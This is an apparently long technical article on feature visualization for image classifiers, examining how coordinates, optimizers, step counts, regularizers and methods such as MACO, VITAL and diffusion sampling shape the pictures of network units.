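Measuring distance in a layer of the network avoids a weakness of pixel distance, which can rate images as similar when a person sees them as clearly different. For example, an image striped in two slightly different greys looks like the odd one out beside a plain image of each grey. Yet its pixel distance to either plain image is only 71% of the distance between the two plain images. Early layers of the network, like a person, separate the striped image sharply from the plain ones. A pixel penalty therefore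 allowed faint patterns across the whole background, while a penalty in an early layer kept the changes to the relevant objects. The choice between pixel and layer distance also matters for the distance-from-start control.

The weight λ controls how much of the starting image is preserved. If it is too small, new objects appear all over the image, and if it is too large, nothing visible changes. The useful range differed between InceptionV1 and another classifier, VGG11, but for each network it varied little across 50 photographs. A researcher can therefore set λ once per network, which leaves less room to tune each picture until it looks convincing.

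*Feature Accentuation* also tests units unrelated to the starting photograph. Starting from a photograph of an iguana, the researchers maximized the class outputs that the photograph had inhibited most, including the one for school buses. The method still produced bus-like features. A viewer who saw only the result might conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana, when the photograph had suppressed that output. A large change, or a large gain in activation, can thus mean that the feature was absent from the photograph, and a photograph that already shows the feature perfectly would not change at all. To address this, the paper combines the resulting picture with a map of which regions of the original photograph contributed to the response. The map is scaled against many other photographs, so an image without the feature can come out entirely masked.

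In another check, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. With the trained network, a photograph of a junco, a small bird, changed towards whichever of four bird classes they chose. As they randomized more layers, the photograph changed towards seemingly arbitrary targets, and eventually the regularizer dominated and the photograph stayed as it was. The bird features therefore came from what the network had learned, not from the photograph or the regularizer alone.

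Even with the penalty, a step size that worked when starting from noise was sometimes too large when starting from a photograph. The image changed drastically from the photograph in the first few steps and never returned to it.

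## Step size, step count and image coordinates in the 2017 InceptionV1 recipe

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert visualized the channels of InceptionV1 with a recipe that many later studies adopted. It starts from noise and runs Adam for 2,560 steps at a step size of 0.05, randomly shifting, scaling and rotating the image by small amounts at every step. The optimizer works in Fourier frequencies instead of pixels, and in colour coordinates that remove the usual correlation between red, green and blue. The code was released as an open-source library, Lucid.

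The coordinates do most of the work in this list, and the reason becomes clear from what happens without them.

### Why ascent on pixels produces fine patterns

Gradient ascent on pixels without a regularizer produces noise, as in the bell pepper run on CaffeNet. *Feature Visualization* reports that a long run also brings out some of what the unit detects, but that meaningless fine-grained patterns dominate the image even when the step size is carefully tuned.

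Part of the problem comes from the way networks reduce resolution. A convolutional layer with a stride of 2 moves its window two pixels at a time, which halves the height and width of its output. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the effect with a 16 by 16 image of ones and a 2 by 2 window with three weights of 1 and one of −1. The layer multiplies each pixel by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is 1 for three pixels in every block of four and −1 for the other. A gradient step therefore adds a regular grid of dots to a uniform image.

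This happens even when all the weights are equal. Suppose every weight is 1 and the windows are three pixels wide, with neighbouring windows overlapping by one pixel. Along each row, some pixels then count twice and others once, so in two dimensions the gradient takes the values 1, 2 and 4 in a repeating pattern. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) traces such patterns to the backward pass through a strided layer. This pass is a transposed convolution, which spreads each value of a small grid over a patch of a larger one. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah had warned in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016) that image generators built on this operation produce checkerboards very easily.

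Max-pooling, another way to shrink a grid, keeps only the largest value in each small window. The backward pass sends the whole gradient to the pixel that held this value, whereas average-pooling divides it equally among all the pixels in the window. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues measured how the gradient's energy was spread over frequencies at different depths of ResNet50 in *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), and found that the share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling layer. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the gradients became clearly smoother. An untrained ResNet50 had much the same jumps as a trained one, so at least part of the fine pattern comes from the network's architecture rather than from anything the unit has learned.

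The gradient correctly gives the rate at which each pixel raises the response, so the patterns are not calculation errors, but they may matter little for photographs. Muzellec and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the gradient and found that the remainder predicted how small changes to the input would change the network's output almost as well as the full gradient did. Herdt and colleagues replaced all but the first strided layer with smoother layers, which they trained to reproduce the originals' outputs. The modified networks had less checkerboard noise in their gradients but classified photographs about as well as the originals, with ImageNet accuracy falling only from 73.29% to 73.12% for ResNet34 and from 76.15% to 76.05% for ResNet50.

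The step size can't separate the fine pattern from the rest, because it multiplies the whole gradient by one number. If the gradient contains equal amounts of a coarse and a fine pattern, each step adds them in equal amounts, and a smaller step only makes both grow more slowly.

Near a peak, the step size can even favour the fine pattern, because it has to be small enough for the steepest direction, and this slows progress in the others. Suppose an image is described by two numbers, the strength l of a coarse pattern and the strength h of a fine one, and the response is −l²/2 − 50h², which peaks when both are zero. The slope is 100 times as steep in h as in l. Any step size above 0.02 makes h overshoot further with every step. At 0.01, h reaches its peak in one step, but l covers only 1% of its remaining distance per step and needs about 230 steps to cover 90% of the way.

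### What a change of coordinates does

Suppose the optimizer works on a list of numbers z, from which a fixed matrix S produces the image: x = Sz. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Sᵀ∇f, where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the pixels. One step of plain ascent is therefore

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + η Sᵀ∇f(xₜ)

where η is the step size. Multiplying both sides by S shows how the image itself moves:

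xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η SSᵀ∇f(xₜ)

If S is invertible, each image has exactly one z, and Sᵀ∇f is zero only where ∇f is zero, so the local maxima are the same images in both coordinate systems. The new coordinates change how fast the image moves in each direction, which changes the path it takes.

For example, S = diag(1, 0.1) leaves the coarse pattern unchanged and multiplies the fine one by 0.1. For a gradient of (1, 1), pixel ascent moves the image by η(1, 1), while ascent in z moves it by η(1, 0.01). The fine pattern moves one hundredth as far per step because its gradient with respect to z is a tenth as large and each unit of movement in z changes the image by a tenth as much.

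With this S, the response for the lopsided peak above becomes −z₁²/2 − z₂²/2 in the new coordinates. It is equally steep in both directions, so a step size of 1 reaches the top in one step. Changing coordinates to even out the slopes is called preconditioning. Before 2017, researchers did this through tricks such as blurring the gradient before each step. *Feature Visualization* explained why these tricks worked by showing that they amount to ordinary ascent in other coordinates.

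Nobody knows the slopes of a deep unit's response in advance, so the recipe takes S from the statistics of photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, and the relation between a pixel and its left-hand neighbour is about the same everywhere in the image. When that relation is the same everywhere, the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated. The recipe then scales the frequencies so that each has equal energy in the new coordinates. Fine waves are much weaker in photographs, so this scaling makes them change more slowly.

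The size of the effect follows from the defaults of Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid. Lucent divides each wave by its frequency. In an image 224 pixels wide, the frequencies along one axis run from 1 to 112 cycles, so the scaling factor for the finest wave is 112 times smaller than for the coarsest. Under plain gradient ascent with equal gradients, the finest wave changes 112², or about 12,500, times more slowly.

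Colour needs a separate correction because the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together. The recipe uses the matrix C of correlations between these channels in the training images, factors it as C = LLᵀ (a Cholesky decomposition) and takes L as the matrix S for colour. Since SSᵀ = C, plain gradient ascent multiplies the colour gradient by these correlations. If every pair of channels had a correlation of 0.9, brightness would change 28 times as fast as hue for a gradient of the same size. The correlations therefore affect the path of the optimization without a penalty in the objective.

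### What Adam adds

These figures hold for plain gradient ascent, but the recipe uses Adam, which divides each coordinate's recent average gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient. On the first step these are equal in size, so every coordinate moves by almost exactly the step size, however small its gradient. With S = diag(1, 0.1) and a gradient of (1, 1), Adam's first step moves the image by η(1, 0.1). The fine pattern changes ten times more slowly than the coarse one, instead of a hundred times, because Adam cancels one of the two factors of 0.1. Likewise, the finest wave in the 224-pixel image starts out 112 times slower instead of 12,500 times.

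Adam is also affected by coordinate changes that have no effect on plain ascent. If S only rotates the coordinates, SSᵀ is the identity matrix and plain ascent follows the same path. The Fourier transform without rescaling is such a rotation, apart from a constant factor. For example, a two-pixel image might have the gradient (1, 0.8). Its Fourier coordinates are the sum and difference of the pixel values, each divided by √2.

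| Optimizer and coordinates | First movement of the two pixels, in units of η |
|---|---|
| Plain ascent, pixels | (1, 0.8) |
| Plain ascent, unscaled Fourier | (1, 0.8) |
| Adam, pixels | (1, 1) |
| Adam, unscaled Fourier | (1.41, 0) |

The gradient points toward a nearly uniform brightening. Adam in pixels makes it completely uniform, but Adam in unscaled Fourier coordinates gives the weak difference between the pixels the same weight as their strong sum, so only one pixel changes. The frequency scaling therefore matters at least as much as the Fourier transform.

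Optimizing the pixels of a large image with Adam probably adds to the fine patterns. *Feature Visualization* compares the steepest direction under three measures of distance: the ordinary one, the largest change to any single pixel, and distance in the decorrelated coordinates. The second measure increased high frequencies and the third reduced them. Adam's first step moves every pixel equally far up or down, which is the steepest direction under the second measure. The notebook that reproduces the article's noisy pixel images with Lucid uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.05, so some of that noise may come from the optimizer. Repeating the run with plain gradient ascent would show how much.

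### Faster search or different maxima

For a response with one peak, preconditioning can only change how long the search takes. With several peaks it can also change where the run ends. In the one-pixel example the run had to jump the valley for this to happen, but with two or more numbers to adjust, even very small steps can lead to a different peak. A second example with a coarse strength l and a fine strength h shows how. Let the response be

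f(l, h) = max(1 − (l−2)² − h², 1 − (l−1)² − (h−2)²)

This function has two peaks of equal height: a purely coarse image at (2, 0) and an image with a strong fine pattern at (1, 2). Both runs below start at (0, 0.5) and use plain ascent with η = 0.1. One works on l and h directly, and the other uses S = diag(1, 0.1).

| Steps | Direct coordinates: image (l, h) | Response | Scaled coordinates: image (l, h) | Response |
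|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 | (2.00, 0.48) | 0.77 |
| 512 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 | (2.00, 0.19) | 0.97 |
| 2,560 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 | (2.00, 0.00) | 1.00 |

The starting image lies in the basin of the fine-patterned peak, and the direct run goes straight to that peak. It would not reach (2, 0) however many steps it took. In the scaled run, l grows quickly while h barely changes, so the image crosses into the other basin after four steps.

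*Feature Visualization* left open whether the new image coordinates only speed up optimization on InceptionV1 or also change which maximum it reaches. It reported that ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it hasn't settled at a worse maximum. This suggests that the coordinates only add speed. But they also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regularizer turned off, which suggests that they change the maximum. The paper noted that a fair comparison is hard because of all the other settings.

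Neither observation is decisive. A pixel run that is still improving may be heading toward a different local maximum. A Fourier run with few fine patterns may have stopped before they had time to grow, because the scaling slows their growth so much.

Evidence from newer networks fits the second possibility. Fel and colleagues applied the Fourier recipe to a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding windows across it. They made ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged the frequency content. The images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs, which had not happened with the older networks LeNet and VGG. Fel and colleagues suspect that boosting the low frequencies no longer works in very deep models, where the high ones "eventually come through", and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025)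 repeats the argument. This is consistent with the derivation, in which an invertible S can delay a fine pattern but can't rule one out. To rule such patterns out, Fel and colleagues fixed the strength of every frequency.

The same experiments suggest that the coordinates could also affect which image the optimization reaches. With the random transformations removed, the Fourier recipe reached a class score of 12.4 on the transformer FlexiViT, and the method with fixed frequency strengths reached 11.7. Images with quite different frequency content can apparently excite a unit almost equally, and the optimization path then has a lot of influence on which of them is found. But the two methods also search different sets of images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an invertible change of coordinates.

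Other later work changes the coordinates without testing where the runs end:

- *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) tried to work out from a finished visualization which objective had produced it. It compared pixels, Fourier coordinates and Fourier coordinates scaled by energy. The look of the images changed notably, but the accuracy of the recovered objectives did not. An ugly picture can evidently carry as much information about its objective as an attractive one, at least for an algorithm.
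- In *Feature Accentuation*, fixing the frequency strengths at those of the starting photograph made the pictures for InceptionV1 slightly noisier and lower in contrast than ordinary Fourier coordinates did. The fixed version is described there as better suited to deeper models, so the best choice seems to depend on the network.
- Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write that Fourier coordinates suppress high-frequency noise and potentially alter the basins. Their published algorithm shows no scaling of the frequencies, though, and uses the plain update rule. On that description the coordinates would change nothing but the overall step size, and the random transformations or some unstated detail of the code would have to account for the smoother images.

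Because both coordinate systems have the same local maxima, a direct test is possible. It would start a Fourier run and a pixel run from the same image, use plain ascent with small steps and no random transformations, and continue until neither response rises. The pixel optimizer would then start again from the final Fourier image. If that image is a true local maximum, the optimizer will leave it unchanged, as it would (2, 0) in the example. In that case, if the first pixel run ended at a different image, the choice of coordinates determined which maximum was reached. If the pixel optimizer instead adds fine patterns and the response rises, the Fourier run had not yet reached a maximum.

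Switching coordinates with Lucent's default settings would confound this test, because the starting image would change too. Lucent draws its starting noise in whichever coordinates the user selects, with a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives even grain in pixels but soft, cloudy noise in scaled Fourier coordinates. To avoid this, the researcher has to choose the image first and compute the matching z from it. The switch in the Lucid notebook also turns on Fourier coordinates and colour decorrelation together. Lucent's introductory guide runs pixels, Fourier alone, and Fourier with decorrelated colours, which lets readers tell the two effects apart.

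### When the run stops

The 2,560 steps of the original article did not become the norm. A Lucid tutorial stops at 512, and Lucent made 512 the default, so a study that keeps Lucent's default runs a fifth as many steps as the original. Other step counts include 256 in Fel and colleagues, 300 in an example from Salesforce's *Feature visualization (PyTorch)*, and 1,000 in Zhu and Cangelosi. Step count alone is a poor measure of how close a run came to a maximum, because step size and optimizer also matter. Fel and colleagues used a step size of 1.0 with a variant of Adam, so their 256 steps may well go further than 512 steps at 0.05.

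Geirhos and colleagues are unusually open about how they chose the number of steps. One of their figures shows three units of an ordinary InceptionV1 beside three from networks they had modified so that the visualizations would show arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa. They used the default 512 steps for the ordinary units but stopped after 6, 32 and 6 steps for the others, because those images looked best. They noted that there is "no principled way to determine the threshold", in line with the existing literature, and that longer runs gave similar but oversaturated images.

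The Mona Lisa that Geirhos and colleagues wrote into the weights of a single convolutional layer gives a simple example of saturation. Such a layer has no best image, for the same reason that a first-layer neuron without a penalty has none. Suppose two pixels start at mid-grey, 0.5, and have weights of 0.9 and 0.3. Early in a plain run they might reach 0.95 and 0.65, so they still differ. Four times as far along, both would have passed 1, the brightest value a pixel can have, and both would be white. The picture keeps its outline but loses its shading. Saturation can similarly make an ordinary unit's mild preference for orange look strong.

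Lucent keeps pixel values valid with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. This softens the cut-off, but if a unit's response keeps rising until some pixel is pure white, the best image lies infinitely far away in the optimizer's coordinates and the run can never fully converge. The run also slows as the pixel approaches white, because the sigmoid is about 25 times flatter at a pixel value of 0.99 than at 0.5. The slope scales both the gradient and the resulting change in the pixel, so plain ascent moves the pixel more than 600 times more slowly at 0.99.

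Stopping early has a different effect, which depends on the coordinates. In the table with two peaks, the scaled run has the right amount of the coarse pattern after 32 steps, but it still has nearly all of the fine pattern from the starting image, and some of that remains even at 512 steps. If the peak had more fine detail than the starting image, an early picture would have shown too little, and a researcher might have concluded that the unit responds most strongly to smooth shapes. Stopping early in Fourier coordinates therefore acts like a regularizer against fine detail, although a paper would not list it as one.

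Stopping early does not make the image natural either. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell photographs from visualizations, using images saved at 15 points in each run, from the start to step 512. It recognized 99.31% of the visualizations, including intermediate ones, for units it had not seen in training.

Differences between pictures are hard to interpret when a run has not converged. Two seeds may be heading for the same image at different speeds, and at step 512 they can look like two facets. A complete failure to move is obvious. The guide to Lucent shows a run without random transformations that returned a plain grey image, and explains that the optimizer probably found no better image nearby. A likely reason is that the unit's output was zero for every image near the start, so the gradient was also zero. More varied starting noise solved the problem. A grey result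 therefore reflects the starting image and does not show whether the unit detects anything.

A convergence curve, which plots the response against the number of steps, would distinguish several of these cases. The step axis should be logarithmic because improvement can continue at an ever slower pace. In the scaled run above, the response climbs from 0.77 at step 32 to 0.97 at step 512 and 1.00 at step 2,560, so on a linear axis the last stretch looks flat long before the fine pattern has gone. A curve that swings up and down suggests that the step size is too large. If the curve is still rising at the final step, the picture is an intermediate result. The Lucid tutorial prints only the last value, such as 1,150.8 after 512 steps for one channel, which doesn't show whether the response had levelled off.

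The response curve can keep rising after the pattern is finished, just because the contrast increases. In that case, stopping earlier would have done no harm. To detect this, a researcher can save the image at several steps, equalize the contrast of the copies and check whether they still differ. Both libraries make this easy by accepting a list of steps at which to save, and they run until the largest. The Lucid notebook saves at steps 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048.

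The stopping point probably matters more for some units than for others. Geirhos and colleagues started from the 20 photographs that most excited each of 84 InceptionV1 units, ran 512 steps and measured the angle between successive gradients. A small angle means that the image keeps changing in the same direction, so slightly later pictures show the same pattern at a different strength. Units with smaller angles over the first few steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). Including later steps weakened this correlation, and a measure of how far the whole path strayed from a straight line had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

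## Regularizers and image priors: one unit, several different pictures

Starting images, step sizes and coordinates affect which maximum a run reaches. A regularizer can also change which image is the maximum, so even a perfect optimizer could produce different pictures of the same unit under different regularizers.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues compared pictures of the same CaffeNet class outputs from seven published methods, each with its own image prior. Without any prior, the bell pepper output had produced noise. Priors that constrain only small neighbourhoods of pixels tended to give pieces of pepper scattered over the image. Nguyen and colleagues judged that a learned image generator gave the most natural colours and overall structure, though they called this judgement subjective. The pictures alone can't show whether CaffeNet had learned what a whole pepper looks like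 or only local signs of one, such as shiny green skin. This is because an optimizer that changes pixels independently adds another patch of skin more easily than it builds a whole pepper, and a generator trained on photographs may complete the pepper by itself.

*Feature Visualization* places the options on a spectrum from using no regularizer to searching through real photographs. Optimizing without a regularizer produces adversarial patterns that have little to do with the network's ordinary use, while searching through photographs brings back the problem of the bird and the branch. Between these extremes, a stronger prior reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

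### Penalties and blurring

A penalty on squared pixel values discourages extreme brightness, which would otherwise let a few pixels dominate the picture. The penalty's strength also sets the contrast, so a faint picture doesn't indicate a weak response.

A penalty on total variation, the summed differences between neighbouring pixels, discourages all fine detail. Suppose a unit takes a row of 100 pixels as input and responds with 10 to alternating black and white stripes and 4 to a single edge. With black at 0 and white at 1, the stripes have a total variation of 99 and the edge has 1. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the stripes score 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 and the edge scores 4 − 0.1 = 3.9. The visualization shows an edge, although the unit responds two and a half times as strongly to stripes.

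Blurring the image during the run has a similar effect. A Gaussian blur with a width of one pixel keeps 95% of a wave that is 20 pixels long but less than 1% of the finest wave, which is two pixels long. *Feature Visualization* points out that blurring is equivalent to a squared penalty that depends on frequency, and that it removes real edges along with the noise. A unit that detects sharp outlines can therefore appear to respond to soft blobs. A bilateral filter, which averages only nearby pixels of similar colour, keeps strong edges but flattens the areas between them, so a picture may look like a cartoon because of the filter.

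### Four regularizers and 300 combinations

Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring and the squared penalty with two clipping rules. They applied the penalty by shrinking the pixel values slightly at every step. They added the clipping rules because nearly every pixel can raise the response a little, so a run tends to cover the whole image with some pattern. One rule sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero, and the other sets the pixels that contribute least to the response to zero. Measuring the contributions exactly would take one pass through the network per pixel, so they estimated each one by multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient.

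The four regularizers have five settings between them. The team drew 300 random combinations, looked at the images and kept four:

| Combination | Shrinkage per step | Blur width (pixels) | Steps between blurs | Pixels clipped for small values | Pixels clipped for small contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | no blur | – | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
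| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90% |

For the gorilla output, combination 1 shows a few important regions, combination 2 mostly fine detail and combination 3 mostly coarse shapes. In combination 4, the clipping rule blanks nine tenths of the pixels. Any empty background comes from that rule and doesn't show that the unit responds more strongly to gorillas without surroundings.

The researchers didn't use a score to choose the combinations. They picked ones that gave recognizable pictures and complemented one another, judged the third the best single setting, and used it for most of their other pictures. Choosing the most recognizable of 300 combinations favours pictures that match what the researcher expects to see. But this selection alone can't explain why a gorilla appears, because the same settings gave other subjects for other class outputs, and the team found that one could nearly always guess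 the class from a set of pictures. The selection mostly affects style. Showing that the unit responds more to the gorilla's outline than to its fur would need other evidence, because one combination shows outlines and another shows texture.

Yosinski and colleagues also used the pictures to argue that a classifier learns more than what separates the classes, such as a jaguar's spots. Earlier, unrecognizable images had suggested the common view that it ignores the rest, such as the jaguar's four legs. The team proposed that the priors used for those images had been too weak. Their own pictures of beetles had structure that spanned more than 100 pixels. Nothing in the four regularizers describes the shape of a beetle, so that shape is good evidence about the network. This argument is harder to make with stronger priors.

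### Random transformations

The 2017 recipe in *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 and crops the padding. These changes remove patterns that depend on exact alignment with the network's grid. A unit that depends on exact position or angle will therefore look more tolerant in its picture than it is.

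Larger transformations visibly affect the picture. Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, trained small networks on brain scans and visualized one channel under a series of transformations, most of which they applied every 50 steps. Rotations and shifts left artifacts along the borders, and resizing sharpened the picture. Random crops made the picture smoother and strongly zoomed in, which might lead a reader to conclude that the channel responds to larger shapes. The same name can also refer to different transformations in different studies. In this one, "jitter" means a random change of brightness, while in most others it means a random shift.

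### Fixed magnitudes: MACO

Fel and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard constraint. Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), is the one that fixes the strength, or magnitude, r of every Fourier frequency at its average over photographs and optimizes only the phases, φ:

φ* = the φ that maximizes the average over τ of a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})))

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into pixels, and τ is a random transformation. The method halves the number of quantities to optimize and has no λ to tune. Fel and colleagues chose to optimize phases because psychophysics experiments had shown that people recognize objects mainly from phase.

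The constraint excludes images such as uniform fields and pure stripes, but it still allows unreadable ones, since random phases with natural magnitudes give a cloudy texture. A unit that responds only to fine stripes will still get a picture with broad light and dark areas, because the energy in the coarse waves is fixed. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture, such as one of a spurious feature, may need to depart from the natural spectrum.

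One experiment compared MACO with the 2017 Fourier recipe and with optimization in pixels, using 500 class outputs from each of three networks (the vision transformers FlexiViT and ViT, and the convolutional network ResNetV2). One measure was the distance between a picture's features and those of photographs of the same class. Another was FID, which compares the whole set of pictures with a set of photographs. Lower values are better for both measures.

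| Method | Distance to class photographs: FlexiViT / ViT / ResNetV2 | FID: FlexiViT / ViT / ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1,473 / 1,097 / 1,248 | 231 / 242 / 313 |
| Fourier recipe | 1,815 / 1,817 / 1,837 | 250 / 258 / 318 |
| Pixels | 1,866 / 1,920 / 1,933 | 247 / 269 / 346 |

MACO did best throughout, though its lead over the Fourier recipe in FID was only 2% on ResNetV2. Both measures favor pictures that resemble photographs, and MACO partly imposes that resemblance. A third measure, which avoids some of this circularity, is how often six other classifiers assign the picture to the intended class. They did so for 48% to 97% of MACO's pictures and 20% to 64% of the Fourier recipe's, depending on the classifier and the network visualized.

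The magnitudes may not be the main reason for these gains. MACO used two transformations (added noise and random crops averaging a quarter of the image), while the rival methods used ten others. When Fel and colleagues removed the transformations on FlexiViT, FID was 325 with fixed magnitudes and 313 without, so fixing the magnitudes did not improve FID by itself. With each method's own transformations, the values were 211 and 259. The transformations also affected activation much more than fixing the magnitudes did, cutting the class score from 11.7 to 5.1 for MACO and from 12.4 to 3.2 for the Fourier recipe.

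The crops can also favor images that repeat an object. If a single object falls inside only a tenth of the crops, repeating it across the whole image can raise the average response about tenfold. The repetitive patterns in many MACO pictures may therefore reflect the crops, and they are weak evidence that a unit responds to several objects at once.

### Learned generators

Nobody has written down a formula for what photographs look like, so some methods learn one from data. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator G that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, the code h, into an image. They trained it to reconstruct photographs from the responses of CaffeNet's fc6 layer, with an extra training signal that rewarded realism. To visualize a unit, the optimizer changes the code instead of the pixels:

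hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ε₁ · ∂a(G(hₜ))/∂hₜ − ε₂ · ∂R(hₜ)/∂hₜ

The search can only reach images that the generator G can produce. A CaffeNet input has 154,587 pixel values, so a 4,096-number code excludes nearly all possible images, including most of the noise. It may also exclude the image that excites the unit most. Suppose a unit responds only to shiny green skin. If the generator has learned to produce such skin only as part of a pepper, the picture will show a pepper. The survey reports that the generated pictures looked much like the nine photographs that most excited each unit. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the generator learned from photographs of the same kind.

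*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (Offert, 2017) discusses images that Gabriel Goh made by applying the generator method to a Yahoo classifier that detects pornography. The images that the classifier rated least pornographic looked pastoral, with hills and streams. Goh concluded that the training set had probably used such scenes as negative examples, and Offert treats this as evidence of human bias in the classifier. The hills and streams could also come from the generator, if it tends to produce landscapes whenever the objective rules out skin and bodies. Running the same generator on unrelated classifiers would show how often it produces such scenes.

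### Matching the features of real photographs: VITAL

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, collects reference images and optimizes a picture until the network's responses to it in several layers have the same distribution as its responses to the references. This objective replaces maximizing the unit's response. For a class output, the references are 50 random training photographs of the class.

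For each channel, VITAL sorts the picture's responses across all positions, does the same for each reference image, and averages the references rank by rank. The loss is the mean squared difference between matching ranks. If the picture's responses are 5, 0 and 9 and the reference averages are 0, 1 and 2, sorting pairs 0 with 0, 5 with 1 and 9 with 2, so the loss is (0 + 16 + 49)/3, or about 21.7. A picture with forty eyes has a high loss if the reference images show two, because too many positions respond strongly. But sorting discards the positions, which probably contributes to the method's trouble with complex arrangements such as an ambulance.

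Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to measure readability without human raters. The table gives the share of class pictures for which CLIP chose the right ImageNet label.

| Network visualized | Fourier coordinates | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7% | 13% | 67% | 69% |
| ConvNeXt | 3% | 7% | 64% | 66% |
| DenseNet121 | 5% | 9% | 59% | 71% |
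| ViT-L-16 | 2% | 4% | 68% | 65% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10% | 18% | 56% | 66% |

The Fourier runs used the same transformations as MACO, so these figures isolate the effect of the fixed magnitudes better than the 2023 comparison did. The fixed magnitudes helped on all five networks, but MACO did far worse than in its original tests. ResNet50 assigned only 29% of its own MACO pictures to the intended class at 224 by 224 pixels, and 2% at 1,024 by 1,024, although the researchers found the larger pictures easier to read. The two teams used different networks and variants of Adam, so the cause is uncertain, but knowing the method is not enough to predict the results. The number of pictures made together can also matter. DeepInversion, another method that uses feature statistics, scored 30% with CLIP in batches of 64 and 5% one picture at a time.

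VITAL produces readable class pictures, but its default loss has no term for the class output. The loss uses the network's earlier layers and the labelled photographs, so scrambling the final layer's weights would not change the picture. A pepper picture therefore shows how the network represents photographs of peppers rather than what excites the pepper output.

An experiment with contaminated references supports this reading. Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and then 20 images from outside the class to ResNet50's references. CLIP's recognition rate fell from 67% to 61%, 56% and then 47%, but ResNet50 still classified more than 99% of the pictures correctly. The references therefore affected the visible content much more than ResNet50's classifications. When the team chose references without regard to class or activation, the pictures became incoherent.

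For hidden units, VITAL does account for the target. The references are the image patches that excite the unit most, and the method weights each earlier response by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. If grass appears behind most of the animals that excite an ear detector, the weighting reduces the grass. A relevance-weighted picture of the class "agaric", a mushroom, kept the cap but lost the stem. It looked less like a mushroom to a person but was perhaps closer to what the classifier used.

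For 90 hidden units of ResNet50, the researchers compared the responses to synthetic pictures with the responses to the 50 photographs that excited each unit most. A MACO picture excited the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from this set about 26% of the time, and a VITAL picture did so about 56% of the time. Although MACO explicitly maximizes the response, its pictures usually excited the unit less than these photographs did, presumably because of the constraint and the transformations.

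### The smallest change to the distribution of images

Zhou and colleagues search for a distribution of images instead of one best image. They look for a distribution q that is as close as possible to p, the distribution of natural images, while keeping the unit's average response at or above m. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q, which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

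The solution takes a few lines. Give the average response a weight β, and add a constant c to make the probabilities sum to 1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to q(x) is zero for every image:

log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − βa(x) + c = 0

Solving for q gives

q(x) = p(x) · e^{βa(x)} / Z

where Z absorbs the constants. The unit's response thus reweights natural images, and β, which grows with the target m, sets how strongly.

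One of the features in the paper seems to detect tennis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only three kinds of image:

| Kind of image | Share under p | Response | Share under q, β = 1 | Share under q, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 90% | 0 | 42.6% | 2.5% |
| Tennis court | 9% | 2 | 31.5% | 13.8% |
| Close-up of a ball | 1% | 4 | 25.9% | 83.7% |

The real feature behaved similarly. Pictures with lower responses showed green surfaces and line markings, and pictures with high responses showed a ball, which is all that activation maximization would have shown.

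This constraint is soft because individual images may fall below m. A hard constraint keeps only images above a cut-off, as a researcher does when collecting the top photographs. For the same average response, the soft version is at least as close to p in KL divergence as the hard version, because it is defined as the closest distribution with that average.

The framework also makes precise the complaint that hand-made regularizers introduce outside bias. Maximizing a(x) − λR(x) is the same as maximizing e^{a(x)} · e^{−λR(x)}, so e^{−λR(x)} replaces p(x). Choosing a penalty therefore means making an assumption about which images are common. Using the squared penalty means assuming that pixels are independent noise around zero, which isn't true of any collection of photographs. The most probable image under a distribution can also be unlike anything drawn from it. Under that noise distribution,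 the most probable image is blank, but a random draw of 150,528 values is practically never close to blank.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the bias with a two-dimensional toy problem in which regularized optimization ends up far from the data. The setup somewhat favors this result, because the regularizer depends only on a point's height and is unrelated to the data.

To sample from q, they use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. Each step of their method, EnergyDPS, has three parts:

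1. The diffusion model predicts the clean image hidden in the current noisy one.
2. The sampler takes its usual step towards less noise.
3. The method computes the unit's response to the predicted clean image and shifts the noisy image along the gradient of that response, in proportion to β.

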